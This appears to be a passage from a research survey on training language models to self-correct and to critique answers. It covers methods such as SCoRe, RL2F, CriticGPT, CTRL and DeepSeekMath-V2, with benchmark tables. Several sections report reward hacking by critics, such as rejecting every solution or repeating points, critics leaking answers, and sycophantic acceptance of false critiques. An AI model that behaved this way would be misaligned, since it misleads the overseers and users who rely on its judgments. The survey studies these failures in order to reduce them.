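*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that directly trains a model to correct its own answers. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed message that there might be an error, and tries again without knowing whether its first answer was right. No one writes a critique of the particular answer, so the method trains the model to notice and fix errors together.

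Fine-tuning on successful corrections worked poorly for two reasons. The corrections fixed mistakes the model made before training, but the trained model made different ones. The model could also do well by improving its first answer and then leaving it alone. In one run, where the data also included right answers followed by right answers, the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The model also stopped changing its answers after ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns.

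SCoRe first trains the second answer while a KL penalty holds the first answer close to the original model's. It then trains both answers, with a bonus for the second:

$$\alpha\big(R(x,\hat y) - R(x,y)\big).$$

If α is 2 and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the second turn's reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

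The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The paper gives changed answers as shares of all problems, and the last two columns convert these shares to r and s.

| Method | First answer | Second answer | Repaired, r | Spoiled, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
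| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

If a model corrected wrong answers and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as the untrained model, a second attempt would raise its accuracy only if its first-answer accuracy were below 24 percent. At SCoRe's rates, that threshold would be 86 percent.

Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, which gives the 15.6-point gain reported in the abstract. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, since 14.4 points of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong ones.

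Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8 percent on the first try. SCoRe's second answer is only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, and takes two attempts. Self-correction compares more favourably when the number of solutions is equal. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting gained 7.4 points when all were independent and 10.5 when half were corrections of the other half.

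### Correct critiques that don't change the answer

When someone else finds the mistake, the model still has to use the correction. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this under nearly ideal conditions. GPT-4.1 mini received each wrong answer, the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It then explained the mistake without revealing the final answer. The model being tested had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

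Good feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the sound feedback. Even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

The researchers used another model to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had not solved. Depending on the test, the classifier attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. These percentages cover only the remaining failures, so they don't show that Claude ignored most critiques.

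On multiple-choice questions, ten attempts are enough to try every option, yet models often kept returning to the same one or two. Forcing them to avoid their earlier wrong answers helped but did not close the gap. Resistance to correction had no clear relation to the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models resisted on different questions.

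This matters for training as well as conversation, because ILF and self-distillation both require a model to change its answer after reading a critique.

### Practice with a teacher

In February 2026, two related teams at Google DeepMind treated using feedback as a skill to train. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). A student model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a teacher that has the solution gives a hint, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns. The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. The teacher gave the solution away in about 0.3 percent of cases.

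One example shows the problem that RL2F is meant to solve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong answer to a differential equation, and the teacher identified the faulty assumption. The model wrote that it would "stick with my answer" and repeated it. After a second hint, it repeated the answer again without any reasoning. The RL2F version also started with a wrong answer, but it used the hints to reach the right answer after another wrong attempt.

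After RL2F training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at using feedback on HardMath2, a difficult mathematics test. With a teacher's help, it also improved from 20.5 to 23.6 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, from 33.3 to 37.0 percent on programming contests, and from 42 to 56 percent on linguistic puzzles. Training on single answers barely changed the average. On ten other multi-turn tasks with no teacher, such as poker and mazes, RL2F raised the average from 46.9 to 51.7, though code editing got worse.

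Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the solution. The student could then act as its own teacher, and it did better this way than with the informed teacher. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that critique prediction can help when combined with a reward for right answers. But Klissarov and colleagues' main measure counts a problem as solved once any attempt succeeds, which has the same effect as oracle stopping. A fair test of self-correction would also track how often the model abandons a right answer.

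Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used much the same training on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model. Training on mathematics made the model better at using feedback in coding, and training on coding did the same for mathematics. Training conversations had at most four turns, but in tests the model kept improving for up to ten. Using a stronger teacher during training made little difference, though a stronger teacher gave more useful feedback in tests.

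The training also raised accuracy on mathematics problems whose details came one message at a time, from 62.7 to 69.9 percent, compared with 63.7 percent after reinforcement learning on single answers. To encourage the model to ask for missing details, the researchers first fine-tuned it on dialogues in which they had replaced some wrong attempts with useful questions. After the full training, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question.

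Neither method stores the content of later critiques in the weights, which Klissarov and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A natural next step would be to use an RL2F-trained model as the teacher in self-distillation, since a teacher that responds more to critiques should give the student more to learn from.

### Wrong critiques that do

A model can also change its answer too readily. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after a single review, without the model being told that anything was wrong. Many of the wrong options in that test look plausible, and the request for a review may have been enough to push the model towards one of them. The prompt's wording also mattered. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent when the prompt asked it to look for serious problems, but only to 58.0 percent when the prompt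 asked it to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misleading feedback easily swayed models.

A model can also misinterpret accurate feedback. Tayal and colleagues point out that it may receive a correct error message from a tool and still blame the wrong part of its code.

RL2F could make this problem worse. The teacher has the solution and critiques only wrong answers, so the student is nearly always right to follow the hint. The student is never trained to reject a false critique of a right answer. Klissarov and colleagues asked whether their training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, but did not test this. One remedy would be to add false critiques of right answers and reward the student for keeping those answers, much as SCoRe's bonus discourages changing right answers to wrong ones.

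Tests need to measure both resistance and deference to feedback. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so a model that accepted every critique would have looked ideal in their test.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Open-ended work has no such check, so self-critique depends on how well the model judges its own draft, which varies with the task. Huang and colleagues note that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate but may miss errors in their reasoning. Both DeepMind teams trained only on tasks with checkable answers, and Cook and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to need more nuanced reward models.

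Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over better work by someone else. It would undermine the first step of self-critique, because a model that overrates its draft would be less likely to look for faults in it. Such a model might also label its draft as preferred over a person's better version, and DPO would then train the model away from the correction.

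## Training models to write better critiques

When a model misses its own errors, a developer can train a better critic. Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning improved when a separately trained critic replaced self-critique, which suggests that feedback quality is the main bottleneck. Training a critic requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. People can judge the critique itself, or a developer can check what happens when a model acts on it.

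### Learning from human critiques

OpenAI trained its early critique models to imitate people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected more than 6,000 summarization tasks, such as describing a story's setting. In one example, a summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write such critiques, and to write summaries, judge whether they have flaws, and revise them.

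People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50 percent more flaws in about the same time, though most of the extra flaws were minor. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries when they had critiques, compared with 54 percent when they did not.

To check whether people were just accepting plausible but false critiques, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers with help found the flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for readers without help. The writers of these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted readers' critiques valid, and 73 percent of the unassisted readers' critiques. The help therefore let readers find more real flaws without noticeably lowering their standards.

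Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People still wrote much better critiques than the best model. The model's critiques improved revisions only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one the model rated most helpful. Sampling several revisions without critiques may have worked better.

### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

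A model may recognise that an answer is poor without being able to tell a person why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could estimate the probability that an answer had a flaw with how well they could critique the answer. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities closed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. An answering model trained on human ratings could learn to exploit the flaws that critics leave unexplained.

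*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar result from training a critic in two ways on solutions whose correctness the researchers knew. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing a model judge of the right verdict. The judge may be partly responsible, since the critic gets no reward for a sound explanation that the judge can't follow.

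The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure what a model knows. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise code with bugs that people had inserted. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time.

### Inserted bugs and invented ones

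CriticGPT, the critic in that OpenAI study, was a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings.

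The inserted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary code, and critics trained only on those critiques did much worse.

On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers exist.

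CriticGPT also raised false or trivial objections more often than people did. In one example, a function meant to open only files inside `/safedir` checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT correctly warned that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request did not mention writing.

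Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward} + w \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 3.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 2.4. Adding w for each comment, the shorter critique scores higher when w = 0.1, at 3.2 to 2.9, and the longer one scores higher when w = 0.3, at 3.9 to 3.6. A developer can change w without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which value would produce the best training data. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims.

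CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. People who read its critiques agreed that 24 percent of the answers it flagged had a serious problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison probably makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24 percent covers only answers that it had flagged.

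In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs was correct, without running either. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would write better code.

### Rewarding the revision

Later researchers often judged a critique by whether it led to a better revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to programming with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a problem and a program, then writes a critique. A second model, which stays fixed during training, uses the critique to revise the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

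The critic writes a group of critiques for each program and is trained on them with the original version of GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each critique's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four critiques lead to a passing program, those two get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Because all four critiques are of the same program, differences in difficulty between problems cancel out.

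An untrained critic seldom writes a critique that leads to a correct program, so reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce. Xie and colleagues therefore started with supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote critiques after seeing the test results, then learned to write them without the results. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a training set of 18,820 problems. The critic and the revising model both began as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

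The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained, shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
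| CTRL, full training | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After full training, the critic matched an untrained critic that could see the test results. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the fine-tuned critic's score, and 2.2 of those points came from breaking fewer correct programs.

After five rounds of critique and revision, the score reached 16.24 percent, which is the 106 percent relative improvement reported in the abstract, though the starting score was very low. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, improve from 20.61 to 25.45 percent over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o solved fewer problems after one critique from the trained critic (33.4 percent) than after one from the untrained critic (35.4 percent).

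### Critics that are too cautious or too aggressive

Rewarding a critic only for the revision can leave it bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in mathematics. A reward of 1 for any correct revision made the critic too cautious, probably because advising the model to keep its answer earns full reward whenever that answer is right. When the reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic corrected more errors but did little to stop the model from abandoning right answers.

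Critique-RL trains these abilities in two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 when the revision is correct and another 0.2 when its judgment is correct, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 45.7 percent without a critic, 53.9 percent with a critic trained by CTRL's method, and 58.4 percent with one trained by Critique-RL. The CTRL critic judged answers correctly 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the Critique-RL critic. Critique-RL's gain over CTRL was smaller on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy was 65.8 percent with Critique-RL and 65.0 percent with CTRL.

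*RefCritic* (2025) rewards both accurate judgments and better revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports that, for building web pages, training on these two objectives in stages worked better than using either alone or mixing them from the start.

### Giving away the answer

A critic that is rewarded based on revisions could simply supply the answer. In the Python example, the explanation "Don't include n" and the answer "Replace your code with `list(range(1, n))`" lead to the same program. Both earn a reward of 1 under CTRL because the reward doesn't depend on the critique's text.

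Xie and colleagues do not report that their critic revealed solutions in its critiques. A critic can only reveal a solution that it can work out, so the risk is greater when the critic is more capable than the model it critiques.

When a critique contains the correct answer, the harm depends on the critique's purpose. ILF trains only on the revision, so a correct answer copied from the critique still makes a good training example, although the critic is then in effect providing a demonstration. A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs the critique's explanation. In self-distillation, a teacher that has seen the solution may teach the student to stop checking its work.

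*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It trains a model to reword questions so that another model reasons better about them, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the other model answers correctly. The second is 1 if the rewording makes the correct answer much easier to predict, which suggests that the rewording contains the answer or a strong hint. The same penalty could apply to a critic, but the threshold would be hard to set because a good explanation also makes the correct answer more predictable.

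If critiques are judged only by whether the revision is correct, a useless critique can earn credit when the model happens to find the right answer on its second try. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a rubric check.

### Critiques of open-ended writing

Essays and research reports can't be checked by running tests, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that reads the prompt, first answer, critique and revision together. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether that aspect of the answer improves, and whether the critique and revision respect the original prompt. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore.

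GRPO uses this score to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic, with four critiques for each answer. The critic's comments then guide revisions, and DPO trains the answering model to prefer the improved revisions to its first answers. In the full method, the two kinds of training alternate for three rounds, so the critic can adapt as the answering model changes.

The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100. The middle column shows the immediate effect of a critique on a revision. The last column shows scores for first answers after DPO, when the model no longer sees a critique.

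| Critic | Revision | First answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 72.33 (no DPO) |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for the critique's quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for a better revision | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B, rewarded by TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, three alternating rounds | – | 76.72 |

The researchers also gave the model critiques that the trained critic had written about other answers. The resulting revisions scored 72.88, lower than revisions made without a critique. This is good evidence that the model used the content of the critiques, since the mismatched critiques came from the same critic and had the same general form.

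The differences between critics are smaller after DPO. The untrained critic accounts for 3.1 of the 3.6 points gained with TAIScore. One likely reason is that every method trained only on revisions that a judge preferred to the first answer, which removed many of the failures caused by weaker critiques. Human raters saw a clearer difference, preferring the model trained with TAIScore on 35 of 50 prompts and the one trained with the larger critic's help on 7, with 7 ties.

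A good critique also has to suit the model that will use it. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but these didn't reliably lead to better revisions. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 3.63 points with a critic trained with that model, and by 2.29 points with a critic trained with a smaller Llama model. TAIScore may still reward a critic for writing the improved passage itself, since the model could easily copy it.

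### Benchmarks of critique quality

A critique's quality rating can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *CriticEval* (2024), a 20-billion-parameter model revised answers using feedback from different sources. On tasks with objective answers, the model's own feedback was rated 7.53 for quality and human feedback was rated 8.00, but the revisions scored 10.3 with its own feedback and 50.5 with human feedback. People may have identified the decisive error more often or included more of the solution.

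Other benchmarks check whether the critic reaches the right verdict, which it can do for the wrong reasons. *RealCritic* (2025) reports that one such benchmark classified about 30 percent of low-quality critiques as high-quality. RealCritic instead scores critiques by the corrections they lead to. This method has the same weakness as CTRL's reward, because a capable model may solve the problem without using the critique. *CriticBench* (2024) tests a model's ability to solve, critique and correct, so researchers can see whether a good correction might come from skill at solving the problem.

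### Checking that reported faults are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed false reasons directly. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a verifier to assess mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. It lists a proof's faults and gives a score of 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 1 for a complete one. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs, so the verifier's reward could depend on how close its score s′ was to theirs, s:

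$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

If a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it skips a step, a verifier that gives it 0.5 for an imaginary arithmetic error still earns the full reward.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

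$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where the first term checks that the report has the required form. If the meta-verifier gives the report about the imaginary error a 0, the whole reward is now 0.

With this check, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality ratings, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The check also doesn't require a report to list every fault, because one real and fatal error can justify a score of 0.

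The meta-verifier also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof. As a hypothetical example, if each run has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent runs have a 97 percent chance of finding it at least once. But if each run also has a 5 percent chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, 16 runs have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, which the meta-verifier can filter out.

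A proof received the lowest score from any run if enough of the reports giving that score passed the second check. It received a 1 if no reported fault passed that check, and the researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

Shao and colleagues used the same check to teach the proof-writing model to assess its own work. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model described its flaws accurately, but it earned nothing if the model presented it as perfect.

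The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a great deal of computation. These results depend on the whole system, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

Rewards for critics have had other exploitable flaws. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a critic rewarded for covering the points in human critiques began writing far too many points. After the researchers changed the reward to balance coverage against accuracy, the critic began repeating identical points when trained for longer. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes reward hacking when about 75 percent of the training solutions were wrong, so a critic could usually be right by rejecting everything. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved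 the problem.

### Learning to solve problems by critiquing answers

Training a model to write critiques may also make it better at solving problems. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trains a model to predict GPT-4o's critique from a question and an existing answer. This prediction loss is its whole training objective, whereas RLTF adds the same kind of loss to its reward. Unlike Forward Prediction, Critique Fine-Tuning doesn't train the model to write the existing answer, which may be wrong. After training, the model answers new questions without writing a critique.

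The researchers used 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites. GPT-4o judged about 56 percent of the answers correct. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
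| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

The fourth row is the most important comparison, because GPT-4o wrote the training text for both that row and the last one. Training on its critiques beat training on its answers by 3.5 to 11.8 points, so access to a stronger model doesn't explain the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues ran further controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on critiques about as long as ordinary answers gave 55.2 percent accuracy, so length explains little of the difference. Training on critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1 percent. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as critic, accuracy was 52.0 percent, only slightly better than training on GPT-4o's answers, so a better critic helps. The researchers found inaccuracies in about 20 percent of 50 sampled GPT-4o critiques, so the method tolerates some errors.

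These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that the model is learning from ordinary mathematical reasoning in an unusual format, since a critique of a wrong answer may work through the correct solution. Training on the same critiques without showing the model the answers would help separate this effect from that of learning to critique.

The researchers also used MATH-500, a sample of problems from one of the six benchmarks, to choose which version of each model to report. This may have raised the scores somewhat, but it applied to every method, so it is unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

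The model trained to write critiques did worse at test time when it critiqued and revised its own answers than when it answered directly, because it missed errors and found fault with correct solutions.

A follow-up, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), used critiques of answers to a single problem. Fine-tuning on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 32.2 to 42.2 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on solutions to one problem lowered it to 22.9 percent. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adapts critique fine-tuning to agents as a baseline, which differs from the original test in mathematics. A limited search found no independent replication of the original comparison.

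The gains seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that agents trained only to predict feedback got worse. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. GPT-4o's critiques contain mathematical reasoning that a model can reuse to solve other problems, while a tool's output mainly describes what an action did.
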